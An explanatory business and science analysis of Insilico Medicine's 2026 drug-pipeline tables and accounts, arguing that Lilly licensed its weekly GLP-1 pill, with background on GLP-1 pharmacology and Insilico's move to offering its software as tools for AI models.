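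Insilico regularly publishes a table of selected drug programs. The version in its November 2025 listing application already includes a long-acting GLP-1 agonist intended for weekly dosing in metabolic diseases. The three versions from 2026 also show which rights Insilico still holds. In four rows of each, Insilico shares the rights with a partner. The other rows divide as follows.

| Version | Total rows | Insilico has worldwide rights | Insilico has no rights | Undisclosed partners |
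|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual results, 29 March 2026 | 23 | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Annual report, April 2026 | 23 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Interim report, August 2026 | 25 | 17 | 4 | 2 |

The first version comes from Insilico Medicine's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026), which came out on the day of the Lilly announcement but doesn't mention the new deal. The three programs to which Insilico had no rights are ISM3091, which it had licensed to Exelixis, and ISM5043 and ISM9682, both licensed to Stemline. The undisclosed partner held Greater China rights to a painkiller that blocks Nav1.8, a channel in pain-sensing nerves. Insilico therefore still had worldwide rights to the GLP-1 drug, among other programs.

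The annual report covers the same 23 programs and does include the Lilly deal. Insilico had worldwide rights to one fewer program, and a second undisclosed partner had appeared. The totals don't identify the program that moved, but the August table shows that it was the weekly GLP-1 drug, listed with an undisclosed partner and no territory for Insilico.

The GLP-1 drug must be one of the four rows in the August table with no territory. Blank cells are easy to match to the wrong row in a table this long, but the other rows rule out a mismatch here. The Exelixis and Stemline drugs account for three of the blanks. The Nav1.8 painkiller, in the row just above the GLP-1 drug, has its own undisclosed partner and territory, and all ten rows below the GLP-1 drug show worldwide rights.

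### Could the partner be another company?

The Chinese drug maker Qilu is another possible licensee of the GLP-1 drug, because it works with Insilico on heart and metabolic diseases. But Insilico had already described the Qilu deal in its March results, when it still had worldwide rights to the drug. The only other new deal in the annual report's text is an expanded collaboration with Tenacia on brain diseases, worth up to $94.75 million.

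The deal totals also suggest that Lilly licensed the GLP-1 drug. Between the two documents, Insilico's total for its significant deals since 2021 rose from over $4.6 billion to over $7.5 billion, and Lilly's $2.75 billion accounts for almost all of the increase. A company that Insilico has never named could still hold the drug, as one does for the painkiller. But this is unlikely, because that company would have had to license the drug almost exactly when Lilly signed, in a deal too small to change the total much.

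### Were there other drugs in the deal?

In a subheading to the March release, Insilico Medicine described the licence as covering "a portfolio of programs spanning multiple therapeutic areas". *Lilly taps Insilico AI in $2.75B deal to expand pipeline options* (Sami, 2026) also refers to multiple candidates. Yet only one program in the table was transferred.

One likely reason is that the table is incomplete. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Unveils Portfolio of Unique Cardiometabolic Assets* (2025) announced two GLP-1 pills, one for weekly and one for daily use. The daily pill was further along, but it isn't in any of the tables. Lilly may well have licensed both. When Exelixis licensed ISM3091, it also got the rights to every other compound Insilico controlled that acted on the same target, and Lilly had good reason to ask for the same.

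But two GLP-1 pills would hardly cover "multiple therapeutic areas". Lilly may have licensed other drugs that never appeared in the table. It may also have rights to a listed drug for certain diseases only, since the table lists territories but not diseases.

Two programs disappeared from the table around this time, but neither disappearance is good evidence that Lilly licensed the drug. A breast cancer drug that blocks the protein CDK4 was listed in April but gone by August. It would suit Lilly, whose Verzenio blocks CDK4 and the related CDK6 in the same type of cancer. But Insilico normally keeps licensed drugs in the table, so it may have stopped developing this one. A kinase inhibitor for pain was in the November 2025 application but not in the March table. It may have returned in August as ISM9528, a pain drug with an undisclosed target.

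### What GLP-1 drugs do

GLP-1 is a hormone the gut releases after a meal. It activates a receptor in the pancreas that increases insulin release when blood sugar is high, and it reduces glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. It also slows stomach emptying and acts on the brain to reduce appetite. Drugs that activate the receptor can therefore treat both diabetes and obesity.

Natural GLP-1 lasts only a couple of minutes in the blood. Novo Nordisk's semaglutide (Ozempic and Wegovy) and Lilly's tirzepatide last long enough to be injected weekly. Both are peptides, chains of the same building blocks as proteins, so the gut digests most of a swallowed dose. Novo Nordisk also sells semaglutide as a pill with an ingredient that helps absorption, but less than 1% of the drug reaches the blood, and patients have to take it on an empty stomach.

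### Why a small-molecule version is hard to design

A small molecule can survive digestion, but it has to activate the same receptor as GLP-1, a much larger hormone. One end of GLP-1 binds to the outer part of the receptor while the other reaches into a pocket within the cell membrane, and together they push the receptor into its active shape. A small molecule has to do this with far fewer points of contact.

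Most of the Insilico drugs described so far block their targets, which is usually easier than activating them. A blocker can often work just by occupying a pocket, but an agonist must also change the receptor's shape. A good pocket-fit score in Chemistry42 is not enough for an agonist, because a molecule can bind strongly without activating the receptor.

Size is another problem. Lilly's own GLP-1 pill, orforglipron, has about a quarter of the hormone's mass. But at roughly 880 daltons, it is still far above the 500-dalton limit in Lipinski's rule of five, so a program that applied the rule strictly would reject it.

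Animal testing is harder too. The mouse receptor differs from the human one at a point several of these drugs need in order to bind, so researchers often use mice with the human receptor, or monkeys. Safety has also been a problem. Pfizer stopped developing two GLP-1 pills, lotiglipron in 2023 and danuglipron in 2025, after signs of liver trouble.

Insilico calls both of its GLP-1 drugs "fully biased". A biased drug activates one of a receptor's signalling routes more than another. The GLP-1 receptor signals mainly through G proteins, which produce the wanted effects, but it can also recruit arrestins, proteins that dampen the signal and help pull the receptor inside the cell. Insilico's drugs presumably favour the G proteins, which could make the effect last longer. Lilly's orforglipron also favours G proteins.

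### What a longer half-life would add

A drug's half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of it. The share left after a given time is:

Share left = 0.5^(time ÷ half-life)

A weekly pill needs a half-life of several days, and few small molecules last that long. If a drug has a half-life of one day, half of it is left when the next daily pill is due, but only 0.8% is left after a week. Half would still be left after a week if the half-life were seven days, which is similar to that of injected semaglutide.

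The main way to turn a daily pill into a weekly one is to reduce clearance, the rate at which the body removes the drug from the blood. If clearance falls to one-seventh and nothing else changes, the half-life becomes seven times longer. One pill of the same strength then gives the same average blood level for a week instead of a day. Insilico therefore emphasizes the "extremely low" clearance of its weekly drug.

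Patients would take 52 pills a year instead of 365, which could help people who forget doses or dislike injections. But side effects could last longer, which matters for a class of drugs that often causes nausea and has sometimes raised concerns about the liver. A drug with a seven-day half-life takes four weeks after the last dose to fall to about 6% of its starting level, compared with four days for a drug with a one-day half-life.

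### How it would fit beside orforglipron

Lilly licensed orforglipron from the Japanese company Chugai in 2018. US regulators approved it for weight loss in April 2026, days after the Insilico announcement, and Lilly sells it as Foundayo. Patients take it once a day, with or without food. In the 72-week ATTAIN-1 trial, people on the highest dose lost an average of 11.2% of their body weight, compared with 2.1% on placebo.

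Lilly already has its own GLP-1 pill, orforglipron, so it didn't need Insilico to enter that market. A weekly pill could succeed orforglipron or be an alternative for patients who don't want to take a pill every day. Licensing the drug would also keep it away from competitors. But many of its sales could come from patients who would otherwise take orforglipron, so it would have to be clearly better in some way to justify large trials.

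Insilico has published too little to show whether the weekly drug is better. The November 2025 announcement says the drug dissolves well, has a long predicted half-life and produces weight loss "comparable or superior to" that of an existing daily pill. It doesn't name that pill or give figures for weight loss, half-life or dose. Zhavoronkov said the company had tested the safety of both GLP-1 drugs in several species, but he didn't give results.

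It is also unclear how far Insilico had developed the weekly drug. The announcement says both GLP-1 drugs had reached the preclinical candidate stage, but lists the weekly one as a "Pre-Developmental Candidate", which could mean that Insilico had not yet chosen the final molecule.

### What Insilico still lists as its own

The two GLP-1 pills were among eight metabolic and heart drugs that Insilico announced three days before the November 2025 collaboration with Lilly. Insilico still has worldwide rights to four of the eight, according to the August table.

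| Drug | Stage in November 2025 | Rights in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly GLP-1 agonist | "Pre-Developmental Candidate" | None; undisclosed partner |
| Daily GLP-1 agonist | Safety studies before human trials | Not listed |
| Amylin agonist, which mimics a hormone that makes people feel full | Early leads | Not listed |
| ISM0676, which blocks the receptor for the gut hormone GIP | Improving leads | Worldwide |
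| ISM6200, which blocks the cortisol receptor | Close to preclinical candidate | Worldwide |
| ISM0900, which lowers Lp(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle | Improving leads | Worldwide |
| APJ agonist, for obesity and metabolic diseases | Improving leads | Worldwide |
| ISM8969, which blocks the inflammation sensor NLRP3 | Safety studies before human trials | Half, shared with Hygtia |

ISM0676 is the candidate closest to Lilly's main business. Insilico took 14 months to go from starting the project to choosing a preclinical candidate, and made fewer than 200 molecules. Insilico reported that ISM0676 and semaglutide together reduced body weight by up to 31.3% in obese mice with the human GIP receptor. This figure covers both drugs, so it doesn't show how much ISM0676 added. Mice also tend to lose a larger share of their weight on such drugs than people do.

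ISM0676 blocks the GIP receptor, whereas Lilly's tirzepatide activates it. Both approaches seem to increase weight loss when combined with a GLP-1 drug, and scientists still disagree about why. Lilly may have been less interested in ISM0676 because it already had a very successful drug that does the opposite.

Insilico designed its GLP-1 pills to work at low doses so that patients could combine them with the group's other drugs. If Lilly now has both pills, Insilico will need another company's GLP-1 drug to use with ISM0676. Insilico also still owns ISM0900, a possible competitor to muvalaplin, Lilly's experimental pill for lowering Lp(a). Insilico reports that ISM0900 worked better than muvalaplin in monkeys.

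### What would settle the question

Insilico could show whether Lilly licensed the GLP-1 drug by naming the partner in its next pipeline table, and Lilly could do so by listing the drug's origin in its pipeline or in a trial registration. Rentosertib took about a year to go from preclinical candidate to its first human trial. At the same pace, a weekly pill that was ready in March 2026 would enter human trials around spring 2027.

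Chemists could also identify the drug without the companies' help. Patent applications normally become public 18 months after the first filing, and the World Health Organization publishes a drug's structure when it proposes a generic name. If a new Lilly GLP-1 pill has the same structure as a molecule in an Insilico patent application, the pill almost certainly came from Insilico. Chemists would have more trouble establishing how many other drugs are in the deal, because Lilly could drop some before they reach a trial or get a name.

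## April to December 2026: payments, other partners and a changed platform

Insilico's revenue almost quadrupled in the first half of 2026, to $106.3 million from $27.5 million a year earlier. Insilico attributes most of the rise to upfront payments. It was eligible for $115 million upfront from Lilly under the March agreement, so Lilly probably supplied most of this money. But Insilico doesn't name customers in these accounts, so every estimate of Lilly's share below is an inference.

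### Insilico's first profit

| US$ million | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 27.5 | 106.3 |
| Revenue from US customers | 21.9 | 95.9 |
| Gross profit | 23.0 | 96.0 |
| Research and development spending | 35.6 | 49.3 |
| Profit or loss | –19.2 | 35.5 |
| Cash from operations | –36.8 | 79.0 |

A drug licence looks very profitable in the period when the buyer pays, because Insilico has already spent most of the money for designing the molecule. This timing helped raise Insilico's gross margin from 83.8% to 90.3%. The company also earned $7.8 million in bank interest, more than a fifth of its profit, because it had more cash on deposit.

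The profit may not last. On the results call (Insilico Medicine, 2026), Zhavoronkov declined to give a forecast and said of profitability, "Whether it is sustainable or not, time will tell". The company can afford some losses, since it had $585 million in cash and similar holdings, enough to cover more than four years of operating expenses at the 2026 rate.

### How an upfront payment becomes revenue

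A company that is paid before it does the work records the money as a contract liability, then moves it to revenue as it does the work. Suppose a partner pays a company $12 million in advance for a year of research. If the company has done a quarter of the work after three months, it has received all $12 million but recorded only $3 million as revenue. The other $9 million is still a contract liability.

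Accountants call this recognizing revenue over time. The alternative is to recognize it at a single point, such as when a customer receives a finished product. Insilico recognized $105.8 million of its half-year revenue over time and only $0.5 million at a single point.

That is surprising for a period with such a large drug licence, since companies often record the full price of a licence as soon as the buyer can start using the molecule. Insilico may instead record it gradually during the handover, when the buyer needs to receive the test data, the instructions for making the drug and often some of the drug itself. Insilico says its revenue from upfront payments depends partly on "the handover progress of out-licensed pipelines".

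Insilico's contract liabilities rose from $2.1 million at the end of 2025 to $29.2 million at the end of June, because customers had paid in advance for unfinished work.

### What the figures imply about Lilly's $115 million

If Lilly had paid the full $115 million by 30 June, Insilico would have recorded each dollar as either revenue or a contract liability. Insilico's contract liabilities for all customers were $29.2 million, so at least $85.8 million of Lilly's payment would have been revenue. The upper limit is $95.9 million, Insilico's revenue from all US customers, if it counts Lilly as a US customer.

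| If Lilly had paid in full | Lilly accounts for all contract liabilities | Lilly accounts for all US revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as revenue | $85.8m | $95.9m |
| Still a contract liability | $29.2m | $19.1m |
| Share of the payment recorded as revenue | 75% | 83% |
| Insilico's revenue from everything else | $20.5m | $10.4m |
| Insilico's result without this revenue | Loss of about $50m | Loss of about $60m |

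Both columns are extremes, and the real figures would lie between them. Either way, Insilico would have made a large loss without Lilly's payment.

If these figures are right, they also suggest how the $115 million was split between existing drugs and new research, which the companies didn't say in March. Insilico would have recorded at least three-quarters of the payment as revenue within about three months of announcing the deal. Research on new targets usually takes much longer, so most of the money was probably for the existing drugs, and Insilico had probably handed over most of what it owed Lilly for them. The remaining $19–29 million could be for research or for a handover that Insilico hadn't finished.

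Lilly may not have made the full upfront payment by June, though. US revenue and contract liabilities add up to $125.1 million, so full payment would leave only about $10 million for all other US revenue and advances from other partners. A year earlier, US customers had brought in $21.9 million. In August, Insilico still described itself as "eligible to receive" the upfront payment, although it may have reused the wording of the announcement. It had only $4.5 million in unpaid customer bills at the end of June, so if Lilly still owed a large sum, it probably wasn't due yet.

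Even then, Lilly was very likely the main source of the US revenue. The other large partners that Insilico names for 2026 are French, Korean, Japanese or Chinese. Stemline, which is based in the United States, owed a milestone payment when the first patient took the cancer drug ISM9682, but Insilico hasn't disclosed the amount. Some of the US revenue may also come from Lilly's November 2025 research collaboration, which the accounts don't separate from the March deal.

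### The payment in Lilly's accounts

Lilly's quarterly reports neither confirm nor contradict these estimates. When Lilly buys or licenses an unfinished drug that has no other use, it normally records the cost immediately as an expense, under "acquired in-process research and development". The March deal came two days before the end of the first quarter, so the charge could fall in either the first or second quarter.

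Eli Lilly (2026) reported charges of $584 million for the first quarter without naming the companies involved. The charges rose to $2,776 million in the second quarter, according to Eli Lilly's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to the US securities regulator. Lilly attributed $1,233 million of this to Orna and $909 million to Ajax, which leaves $634 million unexplained. A $115 million payment to Insilico would fit within the unexplained amount in either quarter. Lilly may also have counted the money for joint research as ordinary research spending, which was $3.8 billion in the second quarter.

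The third-quarter charge gives no further clue, since 金融界's *礼来(LLY.US)Q3业绩超预期，上调全年营收指引至910亿–920亿美元* (2026) attributes it to the acquisitions of AtaiBeckley and Curevo.

Lilly's accounts are unlikely to show Insilico's early milestones either. Lilly puts milestone payments for unapproved drugs in the same line, where a $5 million payment for starting a first human trial would not be visible among the larger sums.

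The second-quarter report gives a rough guide to the royalties Lilly might pay Insilico. Lilly's licence from Chugai for orforglipron, a daily GLP-1 pill, sets royalties at a mid-single-digit to low-teens percentage of worldwide sales. Insilico's usual range is slightly higher. Lilly licensed orforglipron in 2018, before the boom in weight-loss drugs, so Insilico may have been able to ask for more.

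### Other companies using the same platform

Insilico signed nine deals in 2026 up to August, worth up to about $7.3 billion in total. Three of the largest, apart from Lilly's, were with the French drug maker Servier, SK Biopharmaceuticals of South Korea, and Takeda of Japan.

| Partner | Research area | Early payments | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lilly, March | Existing oral drugs and targets chosen by Lilly | $115m upfront | About $2.75bn |
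| Servier | Cancer | Not stated | $888m |
| SK Biopharmaceuticals, June | Immune disorders of the brain and spinal cord | Up to $18m, including near-term milestones | Over $2.5bn |
| Takeda, July | Not stated | About $60m, including near-term payments and milestones | About $600m |

Early payments are usually a better guide than headline value to what a partner has committed. SK's deal has almost the same headline value as Lilly's, but Lilly's upfront payment is more than six times SK's early payments. Takeda's deal has less than a quarter of SK's headline value, but its early payments are more than three times as large as SK's.

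The accounts also show that little of the deals' announced value had arrived. Insilico recorded $2.6 million of revenue from France and just under $1 million from South Korea in the first half. Even if all of that revenue came from Servier and SK, each had contributed only a tiny fraction of its announced total. Takeda signed after the half-year ended.

These partners share Insilico's scientists and software with Lilly. Zhavoronkov said Insilico had more than 20 partner programs and more than 20 of its own, while the company had 333 employees and consultants. Qilu's work with Insilico on heart and metabolic diseases comes closest to Lilly's main business. Lilly may have negotiated exclusive research on its chosen targets, but it didn't stop Insilico from working on metabolic disease with others.

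By 30 June, Insilico had realized $308 million from all its significant deals since 2021, or 2.8% of their maximum value. Leah Liu, its head of capital markets, told investors that this left "$10.6 billion more to capture in future milestones", but there is no guarantee that Insilico will receive that money.

Deals signed before 2026 are worth at most about $3.7 billion. If the $308 million includes Lilly's full upfront payment and the rest came from these older deals, they had yielded about 5% of their maximum value. The low percentage is therefore only partly due to the 2026 deals being new.

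### Progress on Lilly's programs

Insilico's August report lists progress with several partners but no milestone reached with Lilly. It doesn't name any drug from either Lilly agreement or report a human trial of one.

Insilico chose a preclinical candidate for the Chinese drug maker Hisun eight months after they signed, much faster than its usual 12 to 18 months. At that speed, the research that Insilico and Lilly announced in November 2025 would have produced a candidate by July 2026. Insilico didn't report one, but this isn't evidence of a delay. The usual 12 to 18 months hadn't yet passed, the Hisun project may have started with an easier target, and Lilly may prefer to keep its candidates secret.

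The March drugs could reach a milestone sooner, because Insilico had already designed them. Neither company has disclosed which event would trigger the first payment.

### From screens to tools for AI models

When Lilly licensed the software in 2023, a scientist normally opened a program such as Chemistry42, filled in the settings and read the results. Insilico still sells these versions, now called Pharma.AI Classic. In 2026 it also began turning the programs into tools that general AI models can use.

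The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets an AI model send requests to outside programs and receive their responses. Insilico says its tools work with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, among others. In the second quarter, it launched Chemistry42+, which turns a plain-language request into a series of chemistry calculations.

For example, a chemist could ask a general model why potency varies so much within a group of molecules. The model would send the structures and test results to Chemistry42+, which would standardize the data and look for "activity cliffs", pairs of very similar molecules with very different potencies. The model would then explain the pattern and could call another tool to predict how a new version of a molecule would bind. The chemist no longer has to know which program does each step, though someone still has to judge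 whether the answers make sense.

Insilico has made similar changes to its biology software. PandaClaw, a new conversational agent, answers questions about biological data, and Target Claw sorts possible drug targets into tiers. Insilico also added over 1,400 datasets on gene activity in individual cells to PandaOmics, covering more than 100 diseases. These can show which type of cell a disease affects, a detail that measurements of whole tissue may hide.

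Alex Aliper, Insilico's president, said the company was offering its MCP tools to existing clients. If Lilly still has a software licence, its own AI systems may therefore be able to run Insilico's programs directly, but its competitors' systems may be able to do the same.

### Training other companies' models

Insilico now sells to AI companies as well as drug makers. Its Science MMAI Gym service trains customers' general AI models on chemistry and biology problems, using Insilico's own data and tests. Insilico charges membership and training fees. Customers include Liquid AI, which makes small AI models, and Human Longevity, a health company. Tencent's health business joined in July.

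Insilico worked with Liquid AI to train a model for retrosynthesis, which means planning how to make a molecule. The model has 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. That is small enough for a drug company to run it on its own computers instead of sending secret structures to an outside AI provider. Insilico reports that the model beat general models and specialist chemistry models at planning a single step of a synthesis.

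Zhavoronkov acknowledged that large AI companies were "eating AI-powered drug-discovery companies' lunch" in some areas, particularly the search for targets, and said the ability to find them would become widely available. He saw a stronger advantage in chemistry, where he counted more than 700 prediction tasks and said many general models performed far worse. Insilico designed many of the tests behind this comparison, and he admitted to being "a little biased". He expected rivals to need at least a year and a half to catch up, which is short compared with the decade it can take to develop a drug.

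The March agreement fits this division of strengths. Lilly selects the targets for the joint research, and Insilico contributes its platform, presumably mostly to design the molecules. If general AI models keep getting better at finding targets, Lilly will have less reason to pay Insilico to find them.

### Is there more money in drugs than in software?

Zhavoronkov prefers drugs to software partly because, as he told investors, drug makers spend heavily on office programs, clinical trial software and general computing, but little on software for early research. He thinks estimates of the market for such software are too high because they include licensing deals and drug makers' own research. He expects companies that sell only AI platforms to switch to drugs or be bought.

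At first glance, Insilico's revenue supports his view. Software brought in $2.7 million in the first half of 2026, or 2.5% of revenue, while drug discovery and pipeline development brought in $103.1 million. Lilly's $115 million upfront payment equals 219 years of fees for installed software at the maximum annual rate Insilico listed in 2025.

But one deal accounts for most of the gap. Without the $86–96 million that Insilico may have recorded from Lilly, software would have made up 13–26% of revenue, and drug discovery would have brought in $7–17 million, down from $23.9 million a year earlier. Software revenue grew 34% over the same period. The general point still holds, because software's share was also below 7% in each year from 2022 to 2024, but drug income rises and falls with a few large contracts.

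The drug discovery figure also includes research services for partners. Insilico may own none of the resulting molecules, so this income doesn't show that owning drugs pays better. Insilico says its gross margins are higher on pipeline development than on discovery services, which is better evidence, but gross margin leaves out the cost of research on drugs it hasn't sold, including those that fail. The company spent $24.4 million on outside research and clinical contractors in the half-year, and it doesn't publish separate profits for software and drugs.

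The software is valuable despite its low revenue, because Insilico also used it to design the drugs it licenses. A drug maker can pay a few hundred thousand dollars to use the programs, while Insilico can use them to create a molecule worth many millions, though it must also pay for the chemists and laboratory work and accept the risk of failure.

Insilico plans to spend 68% of the net proceeds from its Hong Kong listing on developing drugs, 15% on new AI models and 12% on its automated laboratory. By June it had spent about 11% of the money, and almost a quarter of that went to AI models.

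The strategy could make future deals more expensive for Lilly. Zhavoronkov said Insilico didn't want to "license out cheaply anymore" and would keep its most promising drugs until several companies were ready to bid. He gave the example of ISM9528, the experimental painkiller with an undisclosed target. If Insilico waits for results from human trials, Lilly would have better evidence than it had in March 2026, but it would probably have to pay more and compete with other buyers.
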